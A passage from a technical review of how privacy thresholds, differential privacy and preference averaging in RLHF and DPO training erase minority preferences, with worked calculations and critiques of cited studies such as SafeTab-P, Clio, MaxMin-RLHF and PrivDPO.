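| Total only | 0–499 | 22–999 | 0–4,999 | 94–4,999 |
| 4 age bands for each sex | 500–999 | 1,000–4,999 | 5,000–19,999 | 5,000–19,999 |
| 9 age bands | 1,000–6,999 | 5,000–19,999 | 20,000–149,999 | 20,000–149,999 |
| 23 age bands | 7,000 or more | 20,000 or more | 150,000 or more | 150,000 or more |
| Margin of error per count | ±3 | ±11 | ±50 | ±50 |

A county with 1,500 Japanese residents therefore gets four age bands for each sex, and one with 8,000 gets nine. The noise stays within the margin of error 95% of the time. According to a separate accuracy note from the U.S. Census Bureau (2023), local totals for detailed groups were off by about five to seven people on average.

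In 2010, a group needed at least 100 people to get any count, even for the whole country. In 2020, the Bureau removed the minimum for national and state totals and cut the local minimum to 22 for detailed groups. The data with added noise therefore included many groups that the older rule had hidden, which supports North Carolina's point. Regional groups gained little locally because their minimum fell only to 94. Detailed groups that had fewer than 50 members nationwide in 2010 received only national and state totals in 2020.

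The local minimum of 22 is there more to keep the tables plausible than to protect privacy. The algorithm calculates a noisy count for every group on a public list in every area, including areas where the group has no members. Without a cut-off, the tables would show Kenyans in many places where none live. Haney and colleagues set the cut-off so that a group with no members in an area is left out of that area's results 99.99% of the time.

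The cut-off also removes real groups. With the noise settings that Haney and colleagues report, a detailed group of 10 people in a county has about a 2% chance of appearing. A group of 22 has a roughly even chance, and a group of 30 has about a 94% chance. If the group of 10 appears, its published count is at least 22, more than double its true size. A group missing from these population tables also gets no figures on household type or home ownership, as Sexton, Berghel and colleagues (2024) explain in *SafeTab-H*.

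Because SafeTab-P adds noise, the Bureau can't use it for new products while the order stands. It could still vary the amount of detail by group size, but it would have to use exact counts and much higher minimums.

### The threshold for a private list of values

A developer may want to list the values that appear in its preference data, for instance to write prompts or principles that cover them. Suppose the developer tags each person with one value, such as "the family decides", "an imam takes part" or "no jokes about death". An unusual value on the list would reveal that somebody in the data holds it. The usual remedy is to count the people who hold each value, add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and list only the values whose noisy count exceeds a threshold T. The results below are calculated, not measured on a real preference dataset.

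Privacy requires that a value held by a single person almost never appear. Its noisy count exceeds T with probability ½e^(−ε(T−1)). Setting this equal to δ, the small allowance for exceptions, and solving for T gives

$$T = 1 + \frac{\ln\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, T is about 14.

| People who hold the value | Chance that it appears on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
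| 5 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The threshold applies to the number of people who hold a value, not their share of the data. Fourteen people are 1.4% of a pool of 1,000 annotators but 0.0014% of a million users, so the same rule can remove values held by a much larger share of people in a small annotation project than in a popular chatbot's user base. Weaker privacy lowers the threshold. At ε = 4, T falls to about 4.3, and a value that five people hold appears 97% of the time.

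The bar rises quickly when each person can hold several values. If one person can contribute up to m of them, the noise must be m times larger and the values must share δ, so that

$$T = 1 + \frac{m}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{m}{2\delta}$$

For ten values per person at ε = 1, T is about 155. The Census Bureau faced a milder form of this problem, because one person can report up to eight races and one ethnicity. Haney and colleagues calculate that accepting only three races would have reduced the margins of error by a third, but would also have discarded some people's answers and might have removed some groups from the data. The Bureau kept all eight. A developer who caps the number of values per person faces the same tradeoff, and the cap may discard rare values.

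Privacy requires this threshold only because the names of the values come from people's records. A developer can instead write the list in advance, as the Bureau does with its race and ethnicity groups, and release a noisy count for every entry. With one value per person at ε = 1, the count for a value that five people hold would be off by one on average. About three in every thousand values that nobody holds would show a count of five or more, which is a smaller version of the Bureau's problem with empty places. More seriously, the list contains only the values its writers thought of, so a preference that nobody anticipated still has to come from the data and pass the threshold.

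Merging is the other way to get a rare value past the threshold. Suppose five people want an imam involved in medical decisions, nine want a priest and 30 want family elders. A merged entry, "wants others involved", has 44 holders and will almost certainly appear. But someone writing training examples from that entry will probably think of relatives first. The count still includes the five people, but the processed data no longer show what they prefer, so merging is a form of erasure too. SafeTab-P suggests the compromise of keeping the specific value on the list when its count allows and leaving out any further breakdown.

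### Minimum group sizes in deployed systems

Anthropic and Apple both apply minimums of this kind when they study how people use their products. Neither company's account is about preference data, so these examples illustrate the rule but are not evidence of what preference training loses.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its Claude models. A model summarises each conversation while leaving out private details, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a description of each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few separate accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. The system has no formal privacy guarantee, because differential privacy is hard to apply to rich text descriptions. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial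 conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy, but such an average can stay high even if the rarest topics vanish.

Clio hides small groups on purpose. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Anthropic gives a closer example in its August 2026 appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, a sensitive fact about the members of one recognisable local congregation. If everyone who wanted an imam involved belonged to one small mosque, a rule like this would hide the preference that sets them apart. Anthropic also tolerates less exposure for sensitive subjects, so it is more concerned if someone can narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to 20 real people than if the cluster is about swimming.

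In a pilot described in the appendix, Anthropic shared such clusters with three outside research groups. Each cluster had to include a minimum number of users and conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will protect people better but also hide more small clusters from researchers.

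Withholding a small category doesn't always hide it. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. To prevent this, a publisher has to withhold or blur a second figure, so a category large enough to publish also loses detail.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes how Apple finds popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. Apple asks opted-in users' devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and each device sometimes answers at random. Apple adds enough randomness that "hundreds of people" must use a term before it can be discovered.

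That is far above 14, mainly because every device adds its own noise before Apple receives anything. For example, with simple randomized response on 10,000 devices at ε = 1, the corrected count for a term would typically be off by about 96 people, compared with about one if a trusted party counted first and added noise once. The error grows with the square root of the number of devices, so adding participants raises the number of people a term needs to stand out from the noise but lowers the share of participants it needs.

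For longer texts, Apple combines this noise with synthetic data. A language model generates a large set of artificial emails, and Apple sends numerical representations of them to participating devices. Each device compares these with a small sample of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, with noise added. Apple learns which artificial emails are matched most often and uses them to generate training or test data, sometimes after adding variations and repeating the process. A kind of email that few people write is unlikely to be among the most common matches, and a kind that the model never generated can't be matched at all, even if many people write it.

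## Setting the baseline: what averaging already removes

Ordinary preference training loses minority preferences even when every record is human and nobody has added noise. To measure what privacy protection or synthetic data removes beyond that, researchers need to know how often a group prefers an answer in the human records, how often an ordinarily trained model gives that answer, and how often a model trained on the altered data gives it. If they compare only the last model with the human records, they will attribute to the alteration losses that would have happened anyway. A comparison of only the two models may show no loss because ordinary training had already removed the preference.

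### One score for everyone

Suppose 95% of raters prefer answer A to answer B 20% of the time, and the other 5% prefer it 70% of the time, so that A is now the minority's answer. Across all the records, A wins in

$$0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 70\% = 22.5\%$$

of comparisons. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model fits the data best when it reproduces this kind of average, with each group weighted by its share of the records. The resulting mismatch grows as a group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive.

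In the Bradley-Terry model, a rate of 22.5% puts A 1.24 points behind B. Records from the majority alone would put A 1.39 points behind, and records from the minority alone would put it 0.85 ahead. The minority moves the score by only 0.15, and the reward model ranks A below B for everyone, including the people who usually prefer A. Even if the minority chose A every time, the pooled rate would rise only to 24%. At the original rates, the minority would have to make up 60% of raters for A to score as high as B.

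These figures are calculated and assume that the prompt gives no hint of who is asking. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so the score for an answer to a question that mentions an imam can reflect the preferences of people who write such questions. If the question reveals nothing about its author, the answer gets the pooled score. Noise added to the labels also acts on the pooled 22.5%, not on the minority's own 70%.

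### Preference collapse

A language model trained on these records will usually give A far less often than 22.5% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show why. If p is the pooled rate for A, the exact solution to the usual training objective becomes

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

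where β again sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. At β = 1, the trained model gives A 22.5% of the time. At β = 0.5, it gives A 7.8% of the time, and at β = 0.1 about once in 235,000 answers. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. The majority's own occasional preference for A disappears as well.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* for cases in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace the problem to the reference model. Even at β = 1, if the reference model gives A 5% of the time and B 95%, the trained model gives A only 1.5% of the time. If the reference model never gives A, no reward can make the trained model give it. This bias remains even when the reward model represents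 human preferences perfectly, so more or better human data would not remove it.

The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Developers often stop earlier, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without eliminating it. They also cite earlier measurements in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%. In their own test, they sampled pairs of answers from a Llama model, and the reference model nearly always assigned one a far higher probability than the other. They suspect that this partly reflects length, because every added word makes a text less probable. A view can also appear in many different wordings, so it may survive even if one text expressing it becomes very improbable.

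Matching the pooled rate would not serve the minority well either. A model that gave everyone A 22.5% of the time would give it to the minority about a third as often as they want it. An overall match can also be misleading. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall rate of 50%.

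### What experiments on averaging show

Chakraborty and colleagues used raters simulated by GPT-4 to measure the effect of group size. They trained a single reward model on two groups with different preferences and tested how often it agreed with each group, where chance agreement would be 50%.

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
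| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss had already happened at a ratio of two to one. An ordinary accuracy test could miss it, because if the test data had the same ten-to-one mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be about 69%, slightly better than with balanced groups.

In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) report a gap between groups in a smaller simulation. They programmed three groups of 20 raters to prefer short answers, long answers, or medium-length technical answers, and to follow that preference 80% to 85% of the time. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers trained one simple reward model on three quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time, and with the other two 41.2%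 and 40.3% of the time. Using separate reward models for three clusters of records raised agreement to between 63% and 74% for all three groups.

This study is very weak evidence. It illustrates how conflicting preferences can cancel out in a single reward model, but it doesn't estimate what real minorities lose. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but the groups were the same size, so the gap between them can't show how being small affects a group. Each group's figure comes from roughly 80 test comparisons by about five simulated raters, which gives a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The overall accuracy of 46.9% is no better than guessing. The reward model was a logistic regression on fixed numerical representations of the text, too simple to prefer short answers to one prompt and long answers to another,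 and the researchers did not train a language model on its scores. The raters disagreed about length and style rather than faith or family.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

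The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on different selections of these ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative participants' ratings, as did models trained on white participants' ratings compared with Black participants'. These differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points. People within each group also disagreed widely, so a model trained on one group's ratings still averages over many views.

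The way the researchers recorded and combined the ratings made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating picked at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

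Requiring full agreement discards most of the data, which may explain much of its poor result. But averaging also leaves only one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting therefore seems to throw away useful information about how strongly people objected.

This does not show that keeping every rating preserves minority preferences, because the outcome was toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini, and a model trained on all the ratings still learns a pooled rate. But majority voting shrinks the minority's share further. In the earlier example, A gets 22.5% of individual votes, but it wins only 13% of the labels if three randomly chosen raters vote on each comparison, and 3% if nine do.

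### Error or minority view

Majority voting makes sense when a question has one right answer and the dissenters are mistaken. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that giving the majority some extra weight can help for this reason. In the dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that disagreement to random noise.

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to image generators. They recognise that minority labels include both mistakes and "valid but niche preferences". In one example, 18 of 25 people preferred one of two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat, and seven preferred the other. But their method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of both kinds of label.

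It compares each human label with the predictions of the model being trained and of averaged earlier versions of that model. A label gets a high suspicion score u if these predictions contradict it and vary from version to version. The label's weight in training is 1/(1 + ku), where k is 10 for the smaller of the two image models tested. A label with u = 0.5 therefore counts a sixth as much as one with u = 0.

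Adaptive-DPO works on the paper's own measures. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels lowered an ordinarily trained model's score on ImageReward, a model of general human preference, from 0.16 to 0.00. A model trained with Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34 with the flipped labels and 0.43 with the original ones.

These results show that the method resists random errors, but not that it treats niche tastes well. Random flips don't represent a consistent taste, and a measure of general preference gives little credit for satisfying a niche one. Zhang and colleagues call the two parts of the suspicion score "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but they compute both from versions of the model, not from repeated human answers. A model that has learned the majority's taste will rate a careless click and a sincere dissent as equally unlikely. Zhang and colleagues also argue that unusual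 labels on text are mostly errors because preferences about text are simpler, mainly a matter of length or accuracy, but that is a poor assumption for a question about who should decide a dying man's treatment.

Asking the same person again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when their first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the opposite answer. Ten people are too few to estimate a general rate, but the results still show that one label is weak evidence of a settled view.

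In the pooled example, 84% of the votes for A come from the majority, who rarely choose it but are far more numerous. Someone who votes for A once therefore has only a 16% chance of belonging to the minority. That chance rises to 95% for someone who chooses A in seven of ten similar comparisons, if the answers are independent and the two groups' rates are known.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the influences on a label into the shared reading of an item, the rater's own lasting view of it, the item's difficulty, the rater's general habits, and a momentary slip. Separating a lasting view from a slip requires more than one answer from each person. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) proposes a cheaper check, which is to look for votes that are unusual for the person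 who cast them. For example, a vote for A is more suspect from someone who nearly always picks B than from someone who often picks A.

Raters can also review their own answers. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related and gave their reasons. Two months later, they judged their own and one another's labels. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after self-review, and 1.28 after review by colleagues. Some of the disagreement had been error, but colleagues also rejected labels that the annotators who gave them still accepted. The task was about logic, and colleagues may be even less willing to accept an unfamiliar view when the question is about values.

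Consistency has limits as a test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating questions, rewording them and randomising the order of the answers. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, so filtering can change the baseline. They also warn that one person may consistently read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both will pass a repeat test, although they are answering different questions.

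Most of these checks require knowing which answers came from the same person. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), preference datasets do not reliably include this information. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement came from one annotator who had named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, which nobody could detect without annotator identifiers.

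Keeping the identifiers creates a privacy problem, because repeated answers reveal more about a person than a single answer. If randomized response must provide user-level privacy at ε = 1, the noise that protects a rater would also hide the consistency that distinguishes her view from a mistake.

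## Choosing a privacy method for preference training

To train on preference data under differential privacy, a developer has to decide what the guarantee covers and where to add the noise. Studies of the available methods report how privacy affects average performance but do not break the results down by group, so the statements below about minority preferences come from calculation.

### What the guarantee covers

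Label privacy does not protect sensitive information in a chatbot user's prompts. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks a chatbot about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but its details could identify the writer. Cho and Sun therefore protect the prompt and both answers as well as the label.

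Reinforcement learning has no fixed record to protect, because the model writes new answers as it trains. Changing one early prompt changes the model and all its later answers. *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization* (He and Zhou, 2025) treats each prompt as one "user" and uses it only once. The guarantee limits how far one prompt can change the final model. Despite the word "user", it does not cover everything from a person who wrote several prompts.

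A label can also describe a group. In the World Values Survey experiment by Qi and colleagues, each label is the median of many respondents' answers to a question. The data contain 20 rewordings of every question, all with the same median, and the researchers describe adding noise to each record separately. Twenty noisy copies of a median reveal more than one copy, so a guarantee of ε per record weakens to 20ε for the median.

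### Adding noise to the labels

Before training starts, randomized response flips a choice between two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). With K possible answers, it keeps the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. People can do this on their own devices, so they do not have to trust the developer with their real choices.

*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step training method based on randomized response.

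1. Flip each label with the known probability.
2. Fit a reward model to the flipped labels, allowing for the flips. If α is the probability of keeping a label, the chance that a record shows A as the winner is α times the Bradley-Terry probability for A plus (1 − α) times the probability for B.
3. Subtract a penalty from each answer's score. The penalty is larger where the data provide little information about the answer.
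4. Train the language model on the adjusted scores while keeping it close to the reference model.

Wu and colleagues show that n flipped labels carry about as much information as

$$\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^{2} n$$

unflipped ones. This number is the effective sample size. They tested the method on a Llama model with one billion parameters and 38,821 comparisons of chatbot answers. The table adds the flip rates and effective sample sizes that follow from the formulas.

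| ε | Labels flipped | Effective sample size | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 22,500 | 0.607 |
| No privacy (DPO) | 0% | 38,821 | 0.704 |

The model's win rate was 0.538 before any preference training, so training at ε = 0.1 brought no visible benefit. If the win rates use all 2,313 test pairs, each has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the gain at ε = 0.5 could be due to chance. At ε = 2, the method achieved about 40% of the improvement that DPO achieved without privacy. Some of the remaining gap may come from the difference in training methods rather than from privacy, because Wu and colleagues give no result for their own method without noise.

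The penalty in step 3 grows as ε shrinks and is largest for answers unlike those in the data. An unusual answer that a minority prefers could therefore lose more of its score than a common one, and lose even more under stronger privacy. The experiment does not test this.

The exponential mechanism suits surveys, in which many people answer the same question and the developer needs a single label. It draws that label at random, with odds that favour popular answers. If c_k people chose answer k, then

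$$\Pr(\text{label} = k) \;\propto\; e^{\,\varepsilon c_k/2}$$

If 100 people split 52 to 48, the majority's answer becomes the label 88% of the time at ε = 1. With a 60 to 40 split, the less popular answer becomes the label about once in 22,000 draws. Because the formula uses counts rather than shares, the same percentage split favors the majority more in a larger group. If 1,000 people split 520 to 480, the less popular answer is chosen about once in 485 million draws. Every respondent still has the promised privacy, but the 480 people in the minority have almost no chance of seeing their answer become the label.

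Randomized response has the opposite fault when a developer applies it to a majority answer. At ε = 1, it returns the other answer 27% of the time, whether 48 people chose that answer or nobody did. With either method, the less popular answer's chance of becoming the label differs from the share of people who chose it.

### Adding noise to the updates

Private gradient descent, usually called DP-SGD, leaves the data alone and adds noise during training. Each round has four steps.

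1. Calculate the gradient for each record, which is the change to the model's parameters that the record alone would call for.
2. Clip the gradients, by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise, scaled to C, to every parameter.
4. Update the model.

Clipping limits each record's influence on the model, and the added noise hides the influence that remains. The privacy guarantee covers the whole record because the limit holds whatever the prompt and answers contain. But each training round adds a separate random number for every parameter, which means three billion random numbers per round for a model with three billion parameters.

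Jiang and colleagues tried this with DPO on a Qwen model of that size. At ε = 16, which is weak protection, the trained model ranked the annotator's chosen answer higher in 55% of test comparisons, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for chance. Training took six times as long, and changing the clipping limit did not help. But they used batches of only 64 records, and their error formula implies that noise in the average shrinks as batches grow, so private gradient descent can probably do better than this.

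Another difficulty, identified by Cho and Sun, is that DPO gradients can grow without bound as the probability of an answer approaches zero. Developers therefore have to clip them, which can also affect some groups more than others.

### The World Values Survey experiment

Qi and colleagues compared randomized response, the exponential mechanism and private gradient descent. They trained two language models to predict the median answer to each of 94 survey questions on subjects such as religion, democracy and gender equality. Their error measure is the average distance between the predicted and true medians, as a share of the answer scale, so an error of 0.09 on a ten-point scale is a little under one point. The paper lists each method's best result for the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B.

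| Method | Lowest error | ε at that result |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| Private gradient descent | 0.1453 | 513 |

At ε = 16, randomized response changes almost no labels. For a question with four possible answers, the chance of replacing a label is about one in three million, so there is only about a one in 2,000 chance that even one of the 1,500 training labels changed. The run with randomized response almost certainly used the original labels, and its small advantage over training without privacy reflects variation between runs. The test set is also small, since its 380 items are rewordings of just 19 questions.

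The paper also overstates how much the other two methods increase error. It reports that their errors were 45% and 63% higher than the error without privacy protection, but the errors it lists give increases of 41% and 58%. The published percentages match a comparison with the randomized-response result.

The experiment cannot show what happens to minority answers, because taking the median removes most of them before noise is added. If 55 of 100 people choose "agree" on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", the median is "agree" whatever the other 45 choose. A model could therefore predict every median without learning anything about minority answers.

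A second test is more informative about strong privacy. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers sampled from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that records how opinion in different countries divides over multiple-choice questions. They then scored how closely the model's spread of answers matched the human one, with 1 being a perfect match. The score was 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomized response, it was 0.748 at ε = 1 and 0.836 at ε = 5. The exponential mechanism scored 0.729 and 0.798 at the same settings, and private gradient descent scored as low as 0.698. At ε = 1, both ways of adding noise to the labels lost more than half of the improvement. At ε = 5, randomized response lost about 4% of it and the exponential mechanism about 29%.

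The researchers also measured the probability the model gave its top answer. It averaged 0.75 with weak privacy, above the target of 0.58, so the model exaggerated the leading opinion. The average fell below 0.51 with strong privacy. Qi and colleagues describe this as better preservation of diversity, but the match with human opinion was worse. Randomized response spreads its replacements evenly over the other options, including any that nobody chose, so a flatter set of answers is weak evidence that real minority opinions survived.

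### Rescaling the loss without bias

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO for cases in which only the label needs protection. For each record, the prompt and the two answers fix a direction v in the model's parameters that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO moves the model along v by an amount proportional to ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still ranks the rejected answer higher. If the annotator had made the opposite choice, v would be the same but the multiplier would be ψ − 1. The label therefore affects only the multiplier, so PrivDPO can hide the label without adding noise to every parameter.

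PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \end{cases}$$

At ε = 1, the multiplier is ψ + 0.58 in 73% of cases and ψ − 1.58 in the other 27%. If ψ is 0.5, the model moves by 1.08 either towards or away from the chosen answer. The average is still 0.5, so the method is unbiased. The opposite label would produce the same two movements with the probabilities swapped. Seeing one of them therefore changes an observer's odds on the true label by a factor of at most e^ε. The software multiplies the record's loss by ψ̃/ψ, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each record and runs about as fast as ordinary DPO.

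The table shows how often each trained model ranked the annotator's chosen answer higher, on a public dataset of conversations from Anthropic.

| Model | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomized response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | DPO, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

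PrivDPO also worked on larger models. With 32 billion parameters and ε = 0.5, it reached 65.2%, compared with 55.5% for randomized response. Jiang and colleagues report no results without privacy for models above three billion parameters, so how much privacy affects performance at those sizes is unknown. For the smaller models, they used GPT-4.1 to compare written answers. At ε = 0.5, it chose PrivDPO's answers over those of ordinary DPO in 40% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

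These averages could hide a large loss for a small group. For the Qwen model at ε = 1, privacy lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. That could be a loss of 1.2 points for everyone, or a loss of 24 points on the 5% of comparisons that reflect a minority's preferences and none on the rest.

PrivDPO's advantage over randomized response comes from correcting the bias, not from using less noise. A developer could flip each label once and then minimise

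$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}\, L(\text{observed label}) - L(\text{opposite label})}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. This produces exactly the same two updates as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on user-level privacy, describe a correction of this form for reward models. Jiang and colleagues did not test this corrected version. Their randomized-response baseline was uncorrected, and the two unbiased methods that they also compared with PrivDPO add more noise than label privacy needs. Flipping once also has a practical advantage, since the developer can reuse the flipped labels for any number of training passes at no further privacy cost. PrivDPO draws fresh random numbers in every pass, so its ε adds up.

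Correcting for flipped labels can make minority answers much rarer. In the earlier example, answer A wins 22.5% of all comparisons, and flips at ε = 1 raise that share to about 37%. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, ordinary DPO on the flipped labels would produce a model that gives A about once in 180 answers. On the original labels, it would give A about once in 235,000, which is the result PrivDPO aims for. Removing the bias caused by the flips makes the model more accurate on average but restores the near-total loss of A. Leaving the bias in place would still be a bad way to protect minorities, because it makes every unpopular answer more likely, including those nobody wants.

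Any privacy method must also cover the training before DPO. Developers often first train the model to imitate the chosen answers, which reveals the labels. Jiang and colleagues instead train it equally on the chosen and rejected answers, so this stage uses no preference information. The reference model then learns to write both kinds of answer. This might help preserve unpopular answers, but nobody appears to have measured the effect.

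### Adding noise only to the reward model

Cho and Sun protect the whole record but add noise at only one stage. They keep a pretrained language model fixed and use it to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. They then use private gradient descent to train a single final layer that converts those numbers into a score. The size of this layer's gradients has a known upper limit, so clipping rarely distorts them. The developer can then use the scores to steer a language model in any way without weakening the privacy guarantee, because no later step uses the preference records.

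Other approaches add noise to the language model's own training, or to both stages. When both stages are private, the developer must divide the records or the privacy budget between them. Cho and Sun compared the options on 32,000 comparisons with Gemma, a small model from Google. Their reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 58.9% of test comparisons at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private DPO reached about 52%, and the two-stage method about 53%.

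Cho and Sun's comparison somewhat favours their own method. They judged the reward model by its scores and the other two by the total probability of each answer, which tends to be lower for longer answers. They also didn't test the answers that a language model would write with the reward model's help. Accuracy barely rose as privacy weakened, and Cho and Sun suggest that this is because accuracy is limited by the fixed language model rather than the noise.

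In simulations with known rewards, whether the paper's method beat private DPO depended on how closely the final model had to follow the reference model. With a strict limit on how far it could move and 1,000 records, the paper's method fell short of the best possible result by 0.024 and private DPO by 0.270, which was much worse than keeping the reference model. With a loose limit and only 100 records, private DPO did better, falling short by 0.176 compared with 0.323 for the paper's method. A loose limit lets errors in the reward scores affect the final model more.

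For language models, Cho and Sun suggest generating several answers with the reference model and returning the one that the reward model scores highest. This method can only return answers that the reference model generates. If the reference model writes a minority's preferred answer 1% of the time, that answer appears among 16 candidates in about 15% of cases and among 32 in about 28%. In the remaining cases, the method can't return that answer, even if the reward model would score it highest. Cho and Sun train one reward model for everyone and leave differences between groups of users to future work.

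### Protecting everything a person contributed

Existing methods protect one record or label at a time, and Jiang and colleagues leave user-level privacy to future work. The simple way to extend randomized response to user-level privacy is to divide ε by the number of comparisons each person makes, but Zhang and colleagues show that this scales badly. At ε = 1, raising each person's contribution from one comparison to 100 makes their bound on the error about nine times larger, even though the developer has 100 times as much data.

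Their alternative, AUP-RLHF, adds noise to updates instead of labels. It works in rounds, each with a different set of people.

1. Average the gradients from each person's comparisons, so that everyone contributes one average.
2. Remove people whose averages lie far from the others.
3. Add enough noise to hide any one person within the remaining range, and update the reward model.

An average over 100 comparisons varies less by chance than a single comparison, so people's averages lie closer together and less noise is needed to hide each one. The error bound now shrinks as people contribute more comparisons, and with 100 each it is a tenth of what it is with one. Zhang and colleagues report that AUP-RLHF beat other user-level methods at writing text with a given sentiment and at summarization.

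The theory assumes that everyone shares the same underlying preferences and differs only by chance. Someone who consistently holds a minority view violates that assumption. The more comparisons she makes, the more clearly her average stands apart, so the second step could exclude the people with the most distinctive preferences. This risk is inferred from the design, since the paper's comparisons cover overall performance.

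### Is privacy free with enough data?

Several theoretical papers conclude that the cost of privacy becomes negligible in large datasets. Cho and Sun prove that their method falls short of the best possible model by an amount of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^{2}\varepsilon^{2}}$$

for a fixed strength of the penalty, where n is the number of records and d the number of parameters in the final layer. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The second becomes the smaller one when n exceeds roughly 1/ε², which is 100 records at ε = 0.1. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons is far beyond that point.

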